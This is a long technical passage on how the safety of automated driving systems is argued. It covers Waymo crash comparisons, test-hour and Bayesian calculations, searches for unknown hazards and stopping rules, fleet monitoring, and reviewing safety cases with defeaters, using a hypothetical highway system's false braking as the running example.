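An independent study found a reduction in injury crashes similar to Waymo's own estimate, but it also shows how quickly estimates become less certain when researchers divide the data into smaller groups. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes and produced the 68 per cent reduction mentioned earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 25 to 40 per cent of the human crash rate. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries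 was 81 per cent lower than the human rate, close to the company's own figure of 82 per cent.

False braking would show up mainly in crashes where another vehicle hits the automated car from behind. Waymo's rate for these was 40 per cent lower than the human rate, but the interval ran from 35 to 103 per cent of the human rate, so the data are consistent with no improvement. For crashes involving cyclists, the interval ran from 38 to 369 per cent, based on three crashes. Waymo's larger and more recent data set resolves the question for cyclists, with nine injury crashes against a predicted 65. It also shows 48 per cent fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, regardless of which one was the Waymo. This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the 96 per cent reduction at intersections.

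Each of these comparisons depends on the choice of benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. In partial answer, Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall human-driven fleet and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo collaborated on the study. Empty vehicles explain some of the reduction in injuries, since Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes.

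IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. This comparison can show whether rear-end collisions make up an unusually large share of an operator's crashes, but not how often that operator's cars crash.

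The hypothetical manufacturer can infer very little from this record because its own system is different. Waymo's comparison also excludes motorways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service to fix how its cars operate around construction sites, according to the same tucson.com article.

### When test hours stop counting

The 300,000 hours count only if the test cars brake falsely at the same rate as customers' cars will. Software updates are the most common reason the rates might differ. Over 300 days of testing, the manufacturer would probably change the software several times. An update that makes the camera less sensitive to low sun might make it more sensitive to spray, so the hours driven before the update do not automatically count towards the new version and, strictly, each relevant change restarts the test.

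Developers can look for a trend across versions instead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied software reliability growth models to disengagements, when a human driver took over, in 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. These models estimate how failure rates change as developers remove faults. The paper concluded that the models could help engineers plan tests if they are checked for accuracy and recalibrated. A favourable trend is weak evidence about the next release, because a single bad update can reverse it.

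Waymo pools its crashes across software releases, arguing that smaller groups would have less statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total. Pooling makes sense for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it provides much less evidence about a new release. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash just to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo says its crash data do not establish that a system is safe enough, and it evaluates each new release separately.

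Unrepresentative routes can distort the result just as badly. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for the areas its cars drive in most, but its mileage data do not allow an adjustment for time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. The highway system's test drivers might work from ten in the morning until eight in the evening all summer and rarely encounter low sun. If customers encounter low sun three times as often and it causes most of the false braking, the true rate will be almost three times the measured one. A hundred cars that pass the same signs every day also provide far less independent evidence than the Poisson formula assumes for their hours of driving.

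A computer can simulate 300,000 hours of driving without putting anybody at risk, but those hours support the claim only if the simulated camera makes mistakes where the real one would. Engineers can check this by recreating recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the errors, but they will have almost no recordings of a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 hours. A simulator that matches the real car on common errors may therefore still miss the rare ones that the test is supposed to find.

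Simulation is easier to justify for events later in the causal chain. Whether a following driver can stop in time depends largely on speed, distance, reaction time and grip, which engineers can measure separately. Even so, when Putze and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used simulation to estimate controllability and severity, they call the simulation's validity debatable. They leave open which probabilities in their own formula are suitable for simulation.

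Waymo has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths from its road record, so it has used simulation to study them. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the system avoids the fatal mistakes people make, but reconstructing human crashes cannot show whether it makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as stopping on an open motorway for a shadow.

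### Crediting evidence from before the test

The zero-event formula does not account for anything known about a car before the test. The manufacturer may have a careful design analysis, good results on a test track and a similar system already on the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Engineers describe what they believe about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results.

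A complete prior is hard to defend because it must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer might reasonably be 90 per cent sure that a rate is below some value but have no basis for saying how the probability is spread on either side of it. An optimistic guess about the spread could then replace much of the missing test evidence. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to prevent this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that engineers state only what they can justify. The method then uses whichever of the infinitely many priors consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic answer.

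Suppose the manufacturer's engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the highway system brakes falsely at most once in a million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶. They claim nothing else. The limit is still 10⁻⁵. The worst prior places the 90 per cent exactly at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate the engineers' belief allows. It places the other 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁵, where a car that fails the criterion is most likely to get through the test unnoticed. After t hours without a false braking, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

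0.9e^(−t/1,000,000) / [0.9e^(−t/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−t/100,000)]

The probability that the car meets the limit reaches 95 per cent after about 83,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the original target. If the engineers are only 50 per cent confident at the start, they need about 327,000 hours, which is more than the formula without a prior requires. This fits Betschinske and colleagues' conclusion that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Any reduction has to come from the earlier evidence. The Bayesian 95 per cent also has a different meaning from the 95 per cent in the formula without a prior, because it is a probability that the car meets the limit and is only as good as the prior belief behind it.

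The same approach can give partial credit for driving done under different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. It assumes that an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the probability of failure per scenario is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor bases the second belief on data about driving conditions. In the paper's example, 14 per cent of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9 per cent of summer ones.

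The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in a thousand. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

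The calculation assumes that the software does not change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao had already studied the case in which engineers replace an old version with one they think is better. An assessor who wants to count driving from before an update needs some reason to believe that the new version is no worse, and this is often disputed for systems that rely on machine learning.

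Conservative Bayesian inference also keeps most of the simpler formula's assumptions, including that failures are independent and that the test routes resemble the customers' roads. The prior belief must not rest on the same test hours, or the engineers will count that evidence twice. Most importantly, the method protects against an optimistic spread of probability but not against inflated initial confidence, which usually depends on expert judgement. In the highway example, engineers who began by claiming 95 per cent confidence would need no test driving.

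## When engineers can stop looking for unknown hazards

The calculations of test hours cover a hazardous behaviour that engineers already know to count, on roads they have chosen. Customers' cars will also meet conditions nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous. For the highway system, they might contain the following:

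| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ignores an overhead sign at noon | The car brakes for a sign with low sun behind it |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested the car under a bridge while a train crosses, but it would cope | The flickering shadow of a wind turbine would make the car brake, and nobody knows it |

Searching moves a scenario from unknown to known, and changing the system can then make it harmless.

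Engineers can list the known hazardous scenarios and measure how often each occurs. For unknown scenarios, they can only estimate how often cars will meet them, mainly from how often the test cars still run into new ones.

Clause 11 requires developers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long-term fleet tests. ASAM's industry guide *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says the car must behave safely in known scenarios and be sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones.

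### What each search method can find

Engineers can begin systematic hazard analysis before a car is built. In one method, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to an intended behaviour to identify possible deviations. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, do this for braking, then work backwards through a model of the car to find the errors that could cause each deviation. They point out that a camera can briefly miss an obstacle without harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a longer lapse may cause a collision. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, looked for triggering conditions with system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control one another. Both methods miss whatever the analysts leave out of their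 model, which might include flickering shadows.

Exploratory driving can reveal conditions that analysts didn't anticipate, but it finds common ones first. In his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a longtime specialist in self-driving safety, says road testing is good for identifying "easy" cases but is expensive and potentially dangerous. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently. Test drivers can seek out unusual places, but engineers then can't use the driving logs to estimate how often customers will encounter those places.

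In randomised simulation, a computer varies conditions such as the height of the sun, the spray and the traffic over many runs, and may find a dangerous combination that nobody would have tried. But the simulator cannot vary a condition its designers left out. Koopman's objection that simulation only tests things someone has thought of is therefore right about individual conditions, but too strong about combinations of them. Simulation may also produce situations that never occur on a road.

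Data from cars already in use cover far more driving than a test fleet can. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to search recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A statistical model predicts how known conditions affect the sensor, and a significance test picks out scenes for experts to examine. The experts suggest new triggering conditions, add them to the model and test it again. The method can find weaknesses that nobody suspected, but only in conditions the cars have encountered, and only if the recordings contain enough detail to show the error.

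### Scenario coverage

Engineers who use these methods need a way to judge how many hazards they have yet to find. One common measure is scenario coverage, which *SCOUT* (2025) defines as the extent to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so engineers measure coverage against a classification they have written themselves.

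The result depends heavily on that classification. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. The drives covered every class in a simple scheme after 12,233 segments, but 3,702 classes in the full scheme were still missing at the end. Under an intermediate scheme, the segments fell into 175 classes, and the 15 most common contained three quarters of the segments, so more driving of the same sort would mostly have added to those 15.

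Some recent stopping rules combine coverage with other signs that further searching would find little. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulators that generate driving scenes with AI, lets testers stop when three quantities are small over a recent window of runs: the growth in coverage, the number of new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty about the failure rate. Required categories must also have no unresolved gaps. The testers choose what counts as small. The rule indicates when more runs of that simulator are unlikely to reveal much, but real roads may continue to present unexpected hazards long after that point.

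*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tested its stopping rule on simulated cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. The program checked two indicators every 250 samples and stopped after 2,750, when both were satisfactory. One indicator had already passed its threshold several times while a separate reference measure still showed that the search was inadequate, but the program continued because the second indicator was unsatisfactory. The result is encouraging, but the test was possible because the scenario had only three dimensions. No such reference measure exists for a whole motorway network.

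Companies do not seem to have settled on a rule either. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. They described using coverage measures, mileage targets and engineering experience, and two said time and resources also affect how much testing gets done. Some looked for "data saturation", meaning the car keeps behaving as expected as the miles accumulate. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, but the finding fits the published research. Reviewers who look for reasons to doubt a safety argument also have no accepted rule for when to stop.

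### A stopping rule based on novelty

Good–Turing estimation turns the idea of saturation into a number. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and ecologists use such methods to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing, with new program behaviours in place of new species. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of all encounters

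Suppose the highway system's engineers count an encounter whenever the camera reports an obstacle that the radar does not confirm. They classify each encounter by its cause, such as spray or the shadow of a bridge. After 20,000 encounters, they have seen 300 causes, 40 of them exactly once. The chance that the next encounter has a new cause is about 40/20,000, or 0.2 per cent.

This works because the next encounter can be treated as if it were one picked at random from the 20,000. That encounter would be new compared with the others only if it was the only one of its kind. This was true of 40 encounters, so the estimated chance that the next one is new is 40 in 20,000, or 0.2%.

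A complete stopping rule might be:

1. Before driving, define an encounter and state when two encounters count as the same kind.
2. Set a limit for the chance of a new kind, based on the acceptance criterion.
3. Drive routes that represent customers' driving and classify every encounter.
4. After each block of driving, divide the kinds seen once by all encounters.
5. Stop when the result, with a margin for chance, is below the limit.

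The second step is the hardest because the estimate measures how often new kinds of encounter occur, not how dangerous they are. A new kind of shadow that the software ignores counts the same as one that makes the car stop in the fast lane. If the system has ten encounters an hour, a fleet driving 10 million hours a year will have 100 million encounters, about 200,000 of them of kinds the engineers have never seen. The earlier limit of one false braking in 100,000 hours allows the fleet 100 a year. Even if the known kinds cause none, at most one in 2,000 encounters of new kinds can cause false braking if the fleet is to stay within that limit.

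The engineers have some evidence about this, because each of the 300 kinds was once new. If none of the 300 first encounters caused false braking, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new kind causing it is no more than about one in 100. That is 20 times too high, so a search that looks nearly complete at 0.2 per cent is still far from meeting the criterion. The claim depends on undiscovered kinds resembling those already found, but rarer kinds could well be worse.

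*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a simpler use of the estimate. If testing has exposed no errors, any error would be a new kind, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is at most the chance that it shows a new kind. For the highway system, this upper limit would have to fall to one in a million encounters. That would take about 100,000 hours of driving with only one kind seen once, so the engineers would still have to do much of the driving they hoped to avoid.

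The estimate also changes with the definition of a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors by activity and got 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with few examples. If the highway engineers divided low sun by angle and sign colour, the 40 kinds seen once might become 400 and the estimate 2 per cent, even though the car and the roads had not changed. A definition that is too broad can make the estimate too low by combining situations that require different responses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car may drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but must wait until the worker turns the sign.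 A classification that records only "person, pole, stop sign" would count both as one kind.

Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each kind by its consequences. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but engineers cannot assign a sensible weight to a kind they haven't imagined.

### The heavy-tail argument

Searching for unknown hazards reduces risk only if engineers can find and fix enough of them. Koopman compares two cars that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles. Their developers test them for a billion miles and fix every surprise they see.

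| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | all, about ten times each | about 1 per cent, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | almost zero | about 99 per cent |

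The last row is an addition to Koopman's figures. Both cars produce about 1,000 surprises during the test, and both developers fix everything they find, but the second car is hardly any safer afterwards. Its surprises have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that each is very rare, but there are so many different ones that together they make up most of the risk. Koopman and Wagner (2020) conclude in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that with a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

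Developers can use their own logs to check whether real roads are like the second column. Koopman leaves the question open, with a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. If almost every surprise in the logs is the first of its kind, further rounds of driving and fixing will achieve little.

The arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of hazard. A better camera might remove thousands at once, which would make the argument too pessimistic. But a fix may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained as a single network are harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

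### Limiting exposure

A developer who cannot find every hazard can still limit how often cars encounter them, most directly by restricting the operational design domain. If the highway system does not activate when the sun is low or the road is wet, it avoids every hazard that depends on those conditions, including the ones nobody has discovered.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether a lidar detector still meets its performance target under a new triggering condition. If the data show that the detector misses the target, the manufacturer restricts the domain or the function, or adds a safeguard elsewhere in the system. If there are too few data to decide, the engineers record more data, because they could otherwise mistake an absence of bad results for evidence that the detector meets the target.

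A restriction works only if the car detects when it has left the permitted conditions, which Koopman and Wagner list among the main sources of uncertainty in self-driving cars. A restriction also does not protect against surprises within those conditions, such as the turbine's shadow on a dry afternoon. Robotaxi companies partly deal with such surprises by having remote staff advise a car that cannot interpret a scene. However, Koopman notes that staff may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and by then a car that brakes unnecessarily at 130 km/h has stopped.

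The manufacturer can also begin with a small fleet. Suppose the system really brakes falsely once in 10,000 hours, ten times the limit. A pilot fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 automated hours a year, would have about five false brakings in six months, compared with 0.5 for a system exactly at the limit. The manufacturer would have good reason to stop the rollout, probably before anyone was seriously injured, since only one false braking in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The full fleet of 100,000 cars would have had about 500 false brakings in the same period.

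Koopman and Wagner base their approach to release on this difference between near misses and injuries. They would accept less certainty at release in return for a stricter commitment to monitoring, but only if the evidence already gives a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough. That condition is essential because other road users bear the risk while the manufacturer learns. They reject the argument that safety goals can be low at first because later updates will fix the bugs.

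### How field data can overturn the decision

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires monitoring, which Betschinske and colleagues say can include checking whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that newly discovered problems go back into the SOTIF process, so a scenario encountered by a customer's car can lead to a new specification, new tests and another release decision.

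UL 4600 ties monitoring more closely to the safety case argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements of the system in operation. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators, such as near misses, can warn of harm before it happens.

One claim in the highway system's safety case is that false braking happens at most once in 100,000 hours. The full fleet drives about 830,000 hours a month, so a system exactly at the limit would average about eight false brakings a month and would have 20 or more in fewer than one month in a thousand. If the manufacturer counts 20 in a month, the claim is almost certainly false, however good the evidence looked at release.

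Engineers can use other indicators to test the assumptions behind the claim. If field data show another car close behind in far more than the assumed one in ten false brakings, the limit on false braking is too loose. Engineers can also keep recording new kinds of encounter. If their proportion rises well above 0.2 per cent after sales begin in another country, the original search did not represent that country's roads.

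Before release, the manufacturer should set these thresholds and decide how it will respond if the fleet crosses one, such as by restricting or suspending the function. Otherwise it can find a reason to dismiss each bad month's results.

Some safety claims are much easier to disprove than others. When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it then drives through the spot where it detected the obstacle, so its own recordings can reveal the mistake. If the car doesn't detect a real obstacle and misses it by luck, the recordings may show nothing unusual, and an indicator that relies on the same camera the car used will count this as safe driving.

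## How reviewers test whether the evidence supports the claim

After driving their test hours and searching for unknown hazards, the highway system's engineers have thousands of passed tests, but a reviewer still has to work out what those tests prove. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, list ways a passed software test can mislead. The test cases may leave out part of the safety requirement or cover too few situations. The test oracle, the means of judging whether each outcome was correct, may be faulty. Testers may skip a step or test the wrong version of the software, and a storage error may corrupt the results before anyone analyses them.

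Each item of evidence has to be relevant to its claim, trustworthy, and strong enough. Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than relevance. For example, a test team can show from its records that a driving log is genuine and complete, but it needs to do much more work to show that results from dry roads in Spain are a good guide to performance on wet roads in Belgium.

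To judge strength, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good version of the highway system brakes falsely once in a million hours and a bad version once in 10,000. The good version has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing 1,000 hours without a false braking, but the bad version has a 90 per cent chance, so a clean run hardly separates them. Over 30,000 hours, the chances are 97 and 5 per cent. One measure of this difference, for evidence e, a claim c and its negation ¬c, is

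[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

The confirmation measure is close to zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If the two versions stand for the claim and its negation, 1,000 clean hours score 0.05 and 30,000 score 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to calculated values, because the benefit comes from having to consider the opposite claim.

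### An argument for the obstacle detector

The highway system finds obstacles in its camera images with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example data. When the network reports a stationary obstacle, the software checks whether the radar also detects one before it brakes hard. The top claim for this part of the safety case is that false obstacle reports cause hard braking at most once in 100,000 hours on motorways. Three sub-claims support it, with invented figures:

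| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network reports an obstacle that isn't there at most once in 1,000 hours | Engineers replayed 10,000 hours of recorded motorway driving and found three false reports |
| The radar wrongly confirms at most one in 100 of these reports | Engineers fed 500 artificial false reports into moving test cars, and the radar confirmed one |
| Customers' cars run the tested software and use it only in the tested conditions | Version records, and track tests of the function that switches the system off outside its operational design domain |

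Each of the first two results supports its sub-claim at 95 per cent confidence, calculated by the method used earlier for test hours. The engineers then multiply one in 1,000 by one in 100 to get the figure in the top claim, one in 100,000.

No test in the table supports the multiplication. It is valid only if the radar is no more likely to make a mistake when the camera has made one. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of extra premise a side claim. They want every step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. In an inductive step, the sub-claims only make that claim likely. Hawkins and colleagues observe that inductive steps dominate real safety cases. A deductive step does not remove the doubt, since someone must still show that the side claim is true, but writing the side claim down gives a reviewer something definite to question.

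### What machine learning adds

Reviewers of a neural network have to pay more attention to the data than reviewers of conventional software, because nobody can compare the network's learned values with a specification as they can with code. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its life cycle, which starts with engineers preparing a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI component before they collect data or train a model. They derive the requirements partly from a definition of the inputs the component will receive and from weaknesses discovered in operation. For the highway system, that definition might cover sun angles, types of sign and amounts of spray. A reviewer could then check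 whether the 10,000 recorded hours include all of them.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the specification assumes that somebody has already broken down the risk criterion for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this assumption does not hold for systems that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person, such as the highway system. The engineers must therefore justify the figure of one false report in 1,000 hours themselves.

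Engineers also have to use separate recordings to train the network, compare candidate versions and run the final test. If they study the three false reports, retrain the network until those reports disappear and replay the same 10,000 hours, a perfect score will be very weak evidence of how the network performs on new roads.

The final test supports the numerical claim. If the manufacturer must also reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it needs different evidence, such as records showing that the team tried other network designs and stopped when further training brought little improvement. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, just as meeting ALARP cannot replace meeting a maximum risk limit. Some measures, such as neuron coverage (the share of a network's units that the tests activate), have no accepted threshold for showing that a network is safe.

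Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* why a fixed list of measures suits machine learning poorly. Standards for conventional software prescribe measures for each safety integrity level but do not state how effective those measures must be. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Networks for common classification tasks misclassified between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, even after engineers had applied many of the usual measures. The figures are not directly comparable, because a car can combine many images before it brakes, but they show why the highway system's argument relies so heavily on the radar.

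*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, including the hazard of delayed steering when a model responds too slowly. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

### Separate confidence arguments

Hawkins and colleagues recommend writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. When engineers mix the two, they tend to add material "just in case", and the combined argument becomes so long that neither they nor the reviewers notice what is missing.

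The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which are marks on the links of the safety argument. These links connect a claim to its sub-claims, its evidence, or its context, such as the list of hazards. At each point, the engineers have to give a sceptical reader positive reasons to accept the link, identify the gaps in their knowledge, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

One such gap in the replay test is that the engineers ran the network on an office computer instead of the car's own. They could tolerate this gap if a 100-hour comparison showed that the car's computer gives the same results, because contrary evidence would then be unlikely. They could also argue that a small difference in results would have little effect on the top claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the same two reasons for tolerating a gap in the evidence for an insulin pump, where a word processor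 might have corrupted the design document. Nobody had reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document.

Because engineers could keep closing gaps indefinitely, Hawkins and colleagues suggest matching the effort spent on each gap to the risk it creates, which requires expert judgement. They concede that a large safety case may have too many links to write a confidence argument for each, and would give priority to the claims that reduce risk most. They also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness. In the highway example, engineers would check whether the camera and the radar can go wrong together.

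### One defeater from start to finish

Developers who write a safety case for their own product are likely to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook problems. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, and some of them thought safety cases were too flexible for this reason. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with cases that developers write after the fact or as a paperwork exercise. Hawkins's remedy is a process in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

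Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed, organises that search around defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of the argument. Engineers gain confidence by eliminating them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as a customer's video of the car braking for nothing.
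- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust evidence, such as a fault in the program that counted the false reports.
- An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the reasoning, so that the claim may be false even if everything supporting it is true.

Suppose a reviewer of the highway system raises the undercutting defeater that the radar may be more likely to confirm a false report beneath an overhead sign. Metal signs reflect radar, and some radars measure height poorly. The 500 artificial reports were spread along the whole road, so few occurred beneath signs.

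The engineers feed in 200 artificial reports beneath signs, and the radar confirms 20 of them. Two of the network's three real false reports also occurred beneath signs. If that share is typical, the radar confirms about one in 15 false reports overall. At the network's permitted error rate, the car would then brake falsely once in 15,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. The reviewer was right, and the original argument fails even though all its recorded results were accurate.

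Hawkins and colleagues describe four ways a manufacturer can respond to such a gap: change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument, or collect more evidence. More open-road testing would be useless here, so the engineers change the design. The software now uses a map of overhead signs to discount reflections from them. In a new test, the radar confirms one of 500 artificial reports beneath mapped signs of many sizes and heights. This resolves the defeater for mapped signs but raises a new one against a different claim, because the car might now ignore a lorry that has broken down beneath a sign. The engineers have to reopen their argument about real obstacles before they can release the change.

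One doubt remains about signs that are newer than the map. If one in 1,000 signs is unmapped, these signs could cause at most one false braking in a million hours, which is a tenth of the limit. This figure assumes that every false report occurs beneath a sign and that the radar confirms all those beneath unmapped signs. The bounds in the table already use up the whole limit, but the measured rates are far below those bounds, so the manufacturer's safety manager accepts the doubt as residual.

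Whoever reviews the next software version will need to know why engineers considered a doubt resolved. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to propose 16 criteria for recording a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a safety argument. The card for the overhead signs would state who raised the doubt, which software version it concerned, where it applies and how the engineers tested the remedy. It would also record the remaining risk and what should reopen the question, such as a false braking beneath an unmapped sign. Gohar and colleagues want engineers to keep rejected challenges too, because these help an auditor judge how thorough the search for doubts was. They have demonstrated the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

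### Whether resolving a defeater adds confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework requires this search as part of the case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, summarise its three perspectives. The positive perspective concerns whether the evidence and reasoning support the top claim, as the table does for the obstacle detector. From the negative perspective, engineers look for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the doubts they could not resolve, such as the unmapped signs, which somebody must accept before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI models, treating a case as unfinished until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater.

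Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Someone asked to prove that the highway system brakes dangerously often would have good reason to look for situations that fool both sensors.

Engineers disagree about whether resolving a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument, strengthens a safety case. Diemert and colleagues describe a deductive view, in which resolving it only restores the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. Another view, which comes from defeasible reasoning, gives the case some extra credit because the team found and resolved a reason for doubt.

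The overhead sign example suggests that both views are partly right. If the first 200 tests beneath signs had shown no problem, the team should have become more confident, because the tests would have provided new evidence about a situation it had barely tested. A team that raises 30 trivial doubts and dismisses them in an afternoon has learned almost nothing. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that an author can reword ordinary claims as defeaters, which could make confidence look higher than it should be. A long list of serious defeaters may even be a reason for less confidence, since a team that missed so many problems at first has probably missed others.

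### How practitioners review safety cases

Diemert and colleagues emailed 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 of them. The participants had worked in safety assurance for an average of 16 years, and nine had contributed to automotive cases. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently, then discussed their disagreements. This was a convenience sample, so the numbers cannot be generalized to the whole profession.

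All 19 participants had used some form of review. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. But reviews can differ greatly in how closely they examine an argument. Five participants described checking at each step of the reasoning whether the sub-claims support the claim above them. That kind of review could expose the unsupported multiplication in the highway argument, but a check of the spelling and notation would not. One participant thought engineers relied too much on peer review.

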